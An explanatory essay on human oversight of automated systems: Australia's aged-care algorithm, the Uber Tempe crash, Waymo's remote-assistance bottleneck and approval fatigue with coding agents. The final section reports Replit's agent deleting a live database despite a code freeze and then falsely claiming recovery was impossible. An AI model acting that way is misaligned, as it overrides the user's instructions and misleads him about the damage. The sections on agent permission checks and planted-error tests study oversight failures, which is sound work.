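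Like insurers' reversal rates, neither percentage is an error rate, because most people never ask for a review. A review typically takes 90 days, and some people are too ill or tired to request one.

A reviewer may change a decision because the assessor entered an incorrect answer, even though the algorithm worked as designed. Reviewers may also affirm decisions that the algorithm got wrong. If the same rules bind the reviewer, as seems likely, one who checks whether the delegate applied them properly will affirm a bad result that follows from correct answers. The review figures may therefore miss the cases that an override would correct.

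Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health, conservatively estimated to SBS News that the error rate was within 1%. This is a guess, but even at 1%, about 2,100 people would have the wrong result, more than twice the number who asked for a review. An error of one level is worth between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

### Motor neurone disease and the queue

Motor neurone disease gradually takes away a person's ability to walk, speak, swallow and breathe. Average life expectancy after diagnosis is 27 months. Greg, a South Australian with the disease, had about a year to live when the system gave him medium priority. Rebekha Sharkie's *Advocacy Changes Government Aged Care Priorities* (2026) describes how his member of parliament raised his case in a question to the government.

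The government announced a change that week, and on 5 June 2026 it registered new rules giving people with motor neurone disease urgent priority. It expects about 600 people a year to benefit. They should get their full funding within a month of approval, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Priority aged care for people with Motor Neurone Disease*.

The change affects when the money arrives but not the amount. State motor neurone disease (MND) associations collected 71 assessments from November 2025 to April 2026, before the change, with results ranging from basic entry-level support to level 8. MND Australia's *MND data raises questions over Government claim of fairer aged care assessments* (2026) reports that 60% were at level 4 or below and 31% at level 7 or 8. This wide spread doesn't prove that the tool is inconsistent, because people in the early stages may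 still need little help, and families with a bad result may have been more likely to contact an association. A stronger criticism is that the tool measures people's needs on one day, and the disease can change those needs within weeks.

A rule for one diagnosis also does not help other people who may not have long to live. John Wilson, a 91-year-old who had been ill with sepsis, was assigned level 7 funding of A$58,000 a year, more than his family had expected. The other algorithm rated him low priority, and his family heard he would wait ten months. He died in late April 2026, and the funding came through three weeks later.

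### The case for consistency

The government's main argument is that the old system was unfair. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate inquiry that people with similar clinical needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20–25% of the old home-care packages were at the top level, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. Some places may have had sicker applicants, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

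Pugh also cited about A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. That evidence is weaker, because people may have saved money in case they got worse or been unable to find a provider with available staff.

Money is limited, and an assessor sees only the person in the room. If the number of places is fixed and an assessor moves one man up the queue, somebody else waits longer. Aged Care Insite quotes the government's argument that an "unfettered discretion" to override would risk undermining fairness and slowing access. Experience elsewhere supports some of this concern, since most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm they overruled. (The argument from limited funds has become harder to make, though. Sharkie told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, which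 the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, blamed on providers' lack of capacity.)

The algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, but assessors don't always record the same answers for the same person. One might record that a woman needs help to shower, while another records that she manages slowly. In February, the government's advisory body, the Council of Elders (2026), noted that inconsistent assessor training was leading to differing assessments. Taking away the override therefore removed only one source of inconsistency.

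### The Ombudsman's findings and the Senate's response

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained to the public how it turns answers into results. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

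He also rejected part of the department's defence because the trials and consultations it cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* adds that the department had not enforced its contractors' quality-control duties or verified that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Those failures matter more when the answers alone determine the result.

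Anderson found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier welfare scheme. Robodebt averaged people's annual income over the year and demanded repayment of benefits that many had been entitled to, because they had earned the money in only some weeks. One recommendation was that people affected by automated decisions should have a way to seek review and get plain explanations, and that the rules and algorithms should be public. The other was that a body should monitor and audit these decisions.

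The investigation's evidence is about how the department built, explained and supervised the IAT. It did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, which limits what can be concluded from press reports that the investigator called many results inappropriate.

The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to act. He also called for a comprehensive review of the assessment laws and rules. The government has announced an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

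The Senate had already passed a bill on 2 July, against Labor's opposition, to let qualified assessors vary a result they judge to be wrong. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the assessor used the tool, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they think the algorithm got it wrong. It has not become law. *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a petition from the partner of someone with a brain tumour, accuses the government of blocking it. In November a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in an interim report on Support at Home, including an immediate change in the law to allow overrides, and extended its inquiry by a year.

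### Changing the answers without changing the decision

The department has made it easier to correct an assessment. Until June 2026, the software locked the answers once an assessor had finalised them. Since 29 June, delegates have been able to send an assessment back for editing. The assessor changes the answers, the algorithm runs again, and the delegate can see the old and new results, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.

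Whether this helps depends on why the result was wrong. Suppose that a woman needs level 6 and the tool gives her level 4. There are three possible reasons:

- The assessor entered a wrong answer, for example that she can climb stairs. Editing fixes this.
- The assessor answered every question correctly, but no question captures what makes her care difficult. Editing cannot fix this, because there is no box for the missing fact.
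- The questions capture her needs, but the algorithm gives them too little weight. Editing cannot fix this either.

Edited answers go back through the same algorithm, so editing can correct data but does not provide an exception path. It is still useful, and data-entry mistakes may be common. But it does not help a patient whose answers are correct and whose result is bad. The independent MP Monique Ryan described this situation when the department stressed how much the algorithm relies on assessors' input.

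The government has promised another way to change a result, expected to be available from January 2027. Around the time of the Senate vote in July, Rae said delegates would be able to refer difficult cases to the System Governor, the law's title for the head of the department. Aged Care Insite reports that the result could then change in "extenuating circumstances".

| Route | What can change | Can the result differ if the answers stay the same? |
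|---|---|---|
| Departmental review | The decision | Probably not |
| Editing, since June 2026 | The answers | No |
| Motor neurone disease rule, since June 2026 | Priority, for one disease | Yes, but only the priority |
| System Governor, expected January 2027 | The decision, in exceptional cases | Yes, if the law follows the government's description |
| Senate bill, not in force | The level or priority | Yes |

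The January route would be a real exception path if the System Governor can depart from the algorithm. Anderson doubts that it will be enough. Liao says the escalation pathway lets assessors change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. If it works that way in practice, it will have the same limits as editing.

### Adjusted answers as a hidden override

IAT assessors who cannot change the result can still change the answers to obtain a particular level, though there seems to be no direct public evidence that they do. There is evidence that some have a motive. The president of the geriatric society told SBS News that staff had resigned over results they believed were wrong and could not correct. Their resignations also suggest that they were unwilling to falsify answers, or did not know which ones would make a difference.

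The boundary between judgement and falsification is unclear. If a man can dress himself only on good days, two honest assessors may record different answers. The department tells assessors to use their clinical judgement when completing the tool, so it has moved their discretion from the result to the answers, where it is harder to see.

In a simplified example, level 5 starts at 50 points and a frail woman scores 48. Her assessor believes she needs level 5 but has no way to say so. He changes "needs some help to shower" to "cannot shower alone", which adds four points, and she gets the funding. He has overridden the algorithm, possibly for good reason, but the record shows only the changed answer and not that he overrode anything.

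Because of the false answer, her provider may plan the wrong help, and an honest reassessment next year may appear to show that she has improved. An audit of whether the tool gave the right level for the recorded answers will find no error. If the department uses her assessment to refine the algorithm, as it did with the assessments from 2024–25, it will rely on a false answer about showering and learn nothing about frailty. People with bolder or more sympathetic assessors will also get more money, which is the inconsistency the government wanted to end.

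The department could look for adjusted answers in its own data. An unusual number of people just above the cut-off for a level, and few just below it, would be a warning sign, especially if the pattern appeared for only some assessors. Edits that nearly always raise the level would be weaker evidence, since people rarely complain that their funding is too high. A better check would be to have a second assessor interview a random sample of people without seeing the first assessor's answers.

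Publishing more about the algorithm could make this problem worse, because assessors who know how each answer affects the level can adjust answers more precisely. But families need the same information to challenge a mistake, so this risk is a poor reason for secrecy. An open override would let assessors disagree honestly, which would reduce the temptation to adjust answers.

### What a working exception path needs

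An exception path should let both the delegate and the person affected start a review, because a delegate who sees only a completed form may not realise anything is wrong. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which supports people in disputes over aged care, wants independent advocates to be part of the government's new process.

The reviewer also has to see information that the algorithm ignored, starting with the assessor's notes, and should be able to order a new assessment. The decision has to come soon enough to help the person. For someone with motor neurone disease, a 90-day review takes up about a ninth of the average life expectancy after diagnosis.

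The cost of review depends on how many cases qualify. Assessors complete over 40,000 assessments a month, so if 1% went to a reviewer for two hours each, the work would take about 800 hours a month, or five or six full-time staff. If 10% qualified, it would take more than fifty. Limiting review to exceptional cases keeps the numbers down, but if the geriatricians are right about frailty, that is the wrong limit, because frailty is common among people who apply for aged care, and a fault that affects thousands of people requires a change to the algorithm.

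The government's worry about inconsistency is a good reason to supervise overrides. The department could allow assessors to raise or lower levels, require a short clinical reason and a second signature, and publish override rates by region and assessment organisation. If one organisation raised levels five times as often as its neighbours, reviewers could check whether its clients were sicker or its assessors more generous.

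The department could also use those reasons to see when a rule needs changing. If dozens of assessors wrote that the tool had underrated people with the same fast-moving disease, the department would not have to wait for each family to appeal. It took seven months to give motor neurone disease urgent priority, and the change came only after an MP had raised one man's case in Parliament.

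## Self-driving cars that hand decisions to people

Unlike Australia's aged-care assessors, who may spend hours with a person but cannot change the result, someone who supervises a self-driving car can take control by touching the brake. But she may have only a second or two to realise that she should. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the employee behind the wheel was looking down. Waymo's taxis have nobody behind the wheel, so they send some questions to remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they sent more questions than the staff could answer.

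### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving software was approaching at about 44 mph. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct what happened next.

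| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Events |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The software treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | It predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane |
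| 2.6 | Bicycle | It makes the same two predictions in turn |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | She is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | She is fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins without an alert |
| About 1 | Bicycle | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
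| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg early but never identified that she was crossing. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous locations, so it repeatedly processed her as an object with no location history. It also did not account for pedestrians who might cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

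Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision seemed to require very hard braking, the software waited a second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. When the alert sounded in Tempe, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

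Braking too late to avoid her could still have made the impact much less severe. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. If it had braked throughout at 7 metres per second squared, the most the software allowed, it would have reached her at about 18 mph. (This assumes full braking from the first instant. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the real reduction would have been smaller.)

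Uber's design avoided alert fatigue, but only by withholding the alert until it was useless.

### Several ways to prevent one death

The perception software was faulty, so this is not a case of an adequate model that people misused. But changing any one of three things would probably have prevented the death:

- *The software.* Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, which kept an object's history and allowed for jaywalking. It recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.
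- *The Volvo's own emergency braking.* Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the rest.
- *The operator's attention.* The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

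Both simulations came from companies with an interest in the result, and Volvo's assumed perfect sensors. But in independent track tests, the factory system either avoided a crash dummy or slowed the car significantly, which supports Volvo's finding.

There is no good figure for how safe Uber's software was by itself, because the company's record comes from cars with people ready to intervene. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, they had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car.

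Until autumn 2017, Uber put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and the other to note unusual events on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this gave the driver more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The company therefore knew that operators sometimes stopped watching the road, but not how often.

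### Why it is hard to watch a machine that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial control rooms. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers could not automate. One of these is watching for failures, which people do badly. Even a motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens.

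The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest, using skills that have faded from lack of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene. A company that cuts its training budget as its software improves may be making the remaining failures more dangerous.

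Later research supports the point about attention. The NTSB cites evidence that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails, and it describes humans as very poor at this kind of monitoring. Doctors in the heart-sound experiment missed a much more obvious decline.

In Tempe, the operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, about 11 minutes. Her longest continuous look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

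The NTSB calls this a typical effect of *automation complacency*, its term for poor monitoring of an automated system. That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Streaming records show that a television programme was already playing on her account when the car left the depot, so her attention didn't simply fade during a dull drive. She may have learned from dozens of uneventful laps that she didn't need to watch the road, but nobody can establish this from one person's record.

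### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

A driver who takes over from a car has to reach the controls and work out what is happening around her. The second task can take much longer.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to intervene. The averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20, and drivers holding a device such as a phone took longer. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency.

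Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured understanding in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* by showing 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. Participants then placed the other cars on a plan of the road from memory. Their placements improved with longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

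A driver can therefore have her hands on the wheel several seconds before she knows whether the next lane is clear. These figures do not set a safe minimum time for every handoff, since braking for one pedestrian requires less knowledge than redrawing a whole scene. People in experiments may also be quicker because they expect something to happen.

Still, Uber's handoff probably could not have worked for a distracted operator. Without the delay, the alert would have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, less than half the average time to intervene. The Volvo's own warning would have come about 2.5 seconds before impact. When a failure comes that late, only automatic braking or someone already watching the road is likely to help.

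Extra time doesn't always solve the problem. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had more than four minutes before hitting the Atlantic, but they never understood what the plane was doing, and all 228 people on board died. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, points out that under US certification standards an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. An autopilot can meet that standard even if the pilot has little chance of using the time well.

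### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish, who researches technology and society, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation.

Elish doesn't think operators get the blame in every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the blame went mainly to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had traced the fault over months of inquiry before the accidents became public. Elish expects operators to get the blame more often when an accident receives wide publicity at once and the system has worked as designed.

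Her article uses Tempe as an example, but it came out before the legal cases had ended. In March 2019 a county attorney, Sheila Polk, reviewed the evidence on behalf of a neighbouring county whose prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, gave no reasons, and recommended further analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen (Polk, 2019).

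Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, as Meyer (2019) reports in Fortune, but only the operator was convicted of a crime.

The obvious objection to calling her a moral crumple zone is that she neglected her duty. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Uber had trained her and banned phones. The brakes worked, and she would probably have had time to use them. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's logs showed no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on another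 phone on the passenger seat, so even by their account she was not watching the road.

This objection is strong. Elish's definition concerns blame that falls on someone with limited control, and in the last few seconds this operator had more control than anyone else. But she didn't design the one-second delay, disconnect the Volvo's brakes or decide that she should work alone. Her lawyer told the judge that such a crash was bound to happen eventually once Uber had removed the second employee. That overstates how certain a death was, but the lawyer was right that Uber made the staffing decision.

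The criminal cases fit Elish's concept better than the safety investigation does. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as further factors. The NTSB's job is to prevent accidents, not to assign legal liability, so it could spread responsibility more widely than a court. Without Polk's reasons, it is impossible to tell whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or thought a crime would be too hard to prove.

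### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's taxis have no operator on board who could take over the driving or be held responsible. When one of its cars reaches a traffic light that has lost power, the software treats the junction as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and is now adapting them to its larger scale.

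On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

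The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and in over 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, so the total does not measure failures at dark signals. The total also counts stops rather than cars. There were 829 cars in the area, or about two stops per car, although the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) account of a city hearing describes over 1,500 robotaxis as stalled.

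According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to the hotline for first responders. The same surge could therefore delay a fire crew that needed a car moved.

The driving software seems to have handled most dark signals well, but Waymo's published account doesn't say what share of crossings needed confirmation or how often a remote worker told a car to wait. If workers nearly always approved, the checks caused delay and added little safety, but if they often refused, it would be risky to reduce the requests. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

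Both companies also had to choose what the car would do if no human responded. Uber's car kept moving, which was fatal in Tempe. Waymo's cars stayed still. That is usually safer for one car at one junction, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a city's emergency services.

### How a handoff route runs out of capacity

An example with invented numbers shows how a queue like this can build up. Suppose a company has 400 cars and ten remote workers, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. The workers can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help about once an hour, so fewer than seven requests arrive each minute and nearly every car gets an answer at once.

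During a power cut, each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. If all 400 cars kept moving, they would send 40 requests a minute. The staff can answer only 20, so a queue forms. It stops growing when 200 cars are waiting, because the 200 still driving send only 20 requests a minute. The last car in the queue then waits ten minutes.

In general, once demand exceeds capacity:

wait = N / c − T

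Here *N* is the number of cars, *c* is the number of requests staff can answer per minute, and *T* is the number of minutes a car drives between requests. The wait includes the time taken to answer.

| Situation | Wait for each request | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | about 30 seconds | 3 |
| Power cut | 10 minutes | 200 |
| Power cut, 15 workers | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 100 |
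| Power cut, 800 cars | 30 minutes | 600 |
| Power cut, cars ask a quarter as often | about 30 seconds | 5 |

Doubling the fleet triples the wait during the power cut. On a normal day, the company would hardly notice the larger fleet, because ten workers could still keep up with the 13 or so requests a minute from 800 cars. Good response times on ordinary days are therefore weak evidence that the route can cope in an emergency. Staffing based on averages works when cars run into trouble independently, but a power cut affects them all at once.

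The example optimistically assumes that every car can drive away once it gets an answer. Photographs from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and an answer does not help a car that is stuck behind another one still in the queue. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, staff might have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each one separately.

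Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation for its real fleet. In January the company declined to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later. At the city hearing in March, it still would not give the ratio of remote workers to cars.

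### California's response

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The provisions on emergencies took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The rules cover several of the problems seen in San Francisco:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports.
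- When emergency officials close off an area, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, according to Automotive Fleet.
- Remote staff must meet training and qualification standards. Those who actually drive a car from a distance need a special permit, while those who only assist it need an ordinary driving licence. The original proposal required a permit for both, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).
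- Companies must report when their cars become immobilised, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

The hotline rule should help a fire crew reach someone quickly, but that will not clear the road if the person who answers cannot move the car. A licence requirement also does not affect how many people are on duty.

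The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service, has not ruled on whether Waymo's remote staffing was adequate. In May the commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. Huneycutt's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records the staff's approval, on 14 August, of Waymo's expansion to more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco power cut. The staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that wider policy belonged in a separate rulemaking, which the commission opened in August 2025.

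In that rulemaking, the commission asked whether it should set a maximum time for customer support to reach a passenger. Waymo opposed any such standard because staffing and response times may change as fleets grow and cars need less help. The last row of the table shows that cutting requests can work better than hiring, so Waymo's argument is reasonable against fixing the number of workers, but it is weaker against a maximum wait, because a company could meet that limit by hiring or by cutting requests.

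A limit on customer support times would cover passengers who need help but not cars waiting for permission to move. None of the DMV provisions above limits how long those cars can wait or how many can share one remote worker. The closest provision is the power to restrict fleet size, but to use it before the next power cut, the DMV would need to know how many requests the remote staff can handle when most of the fleet sends them at once.

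## People who approve the actions of coding agents

Waymo's remote staff answer requests from cars they are not riding in. People who use coding agents get similar requests from software doing their own work, so each one delays a job they want finished.

A *coding agent* is a language model connected to tools that read and edit files and run commands. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug in a website's checkout page. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. A long task can take hundreds of these steps.

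Coding agents may pause and ask the user before taking actions that could do damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and searches files without asking. Under its original default settings, it asked before changing any file or running any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user sees the proposed edit or command and can allow it once, allow similar ones from then on, or refuse.

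People who approve an agent's commands often can't judge them from the text alone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on his own machine. A command to empty a database is routine on a test database and disastrous on the live one, and the wording may be identical in both cases.

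### How often users approve

In the same post, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of permission requests. It warned of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This resembles alert fatigue among prescribers, except that tired prescribers dismiss warnings rather than grant requests.

A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. The agent may have improved or the mix of requests may have changed, so the rise doesn't show that users became less careful. Both figures exclude actions that users are no longer asked to approve. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without an approval request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

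Experienced users skip step-by-step approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. An Anthropic study from February 2026, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), found that users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. The Decoder reports from the same study that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

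Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in. That may be a better way to supervise, as long as the user is actually watching. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody's habits had changed.

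### Two users with the same approval rate

If an agent rarely proposes anything dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve nearly every request, and so will someone who doesn't read them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. One user refuses all 100, plus 2% of the harmless requests because she would rather do the job another way. Another user refuses 3% of all requests at random.

| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
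|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 198 of 9,900 | 297 of 9,900 |
| Share of all requests approved | 97% | 97% |

Neither of Anthropic's posts gives the share of real requests that are dangerous, so the 97% cannot settle which user is more typical.

Planted errors can settle it, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.) Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer, which assesses actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The overlap between the two follows from the published counts:

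| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce such a drop. But each tester saw only one planted command, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its timing was random, so the testers who saw it late may have been approving requests faster from the start. Fatigue within a session also cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, since about 83% did so even early on. Some may have already formed the habit of approving requests in earlier work, and others may not have understood the command.

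The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the test had weaknesses. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so the 13.6% figure may be too low for people at their real jobs. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to spot. Anthropic was also testing its own product against the alternative it wanted to replace.

An employer could check individual reviewers with only a few planted errors. Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 80% of them and an inattentive one 15%. If the test had five planted errors and reviewers had to catch at least three, 94% of attentive reviewers would pass, along with about 3% of inattentive ones. The errors would have to be harmless if approved. They would also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, or reviewers would only learn to recognise the test.

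### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planted errors, which they call canaries, as part of a larger argument. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent erodes the attention and skill the job requires. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The user has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time.
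2. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them.
3. She falls back on shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
4. Because she does less of the work herself, she loses the skill to judge it, as Bainbridge warned.
5. If developers treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, the agent may come to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careless approval more likely.

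The evidence is weaker for the later steps. This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Studies of developers and users' own accounts support the first three steps. The fourth relies heavily on studies of other activities, including one of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The claim needs evidence that developers catch fewer errors after months of supervising an agent, but Mitchell and colleagues do not measure this. Anthropic's test found poor attention in one session, which doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. The fifth step is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential".

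They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Their best reply is that users of a search engine evaluate results, whereas users of an agent authorise actions, often while a plan is already running. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and the February usage data could even be a sign that they are adapting.

A harder objection is that restoring people's attention may be the wrong goal if software can do most of the checking. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this, since their proposals include automated checks. But they argue that tools alone cannot fix long sessions or targets that reward output over scrutiny. They also want the overseer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work. A programmer working alone with her agent can't meet that condition, because she is waiting for the result.

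### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to freeze the code and do nothing without his approval. It still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

According to the account Lemkin's side published on SaaStr, he had repeated his instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. His instructions were only text for the model to read, and nothing in the software blocked a command that broke them. He also hadn't realised that the app used a single database for both testing and live data. Approval fatigue played no part, because Lemkin was paying attention and never received a request he could refuse.

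The agent's messages then misled Lemkin by stating that he could not restore the data. Replit's documentation already described how to return a project to an earlier state, as The Stack points out, and Lemkin recovered the records. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim. News coverage also repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but the same model generated that text, so it is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command.

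Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible, in a post that NDTV quotes. He promised a refund and an investigation, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones. It also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. An agent that ignores a clear instruction is not technically adequate, but separate databases would have protected the live data even from this one.

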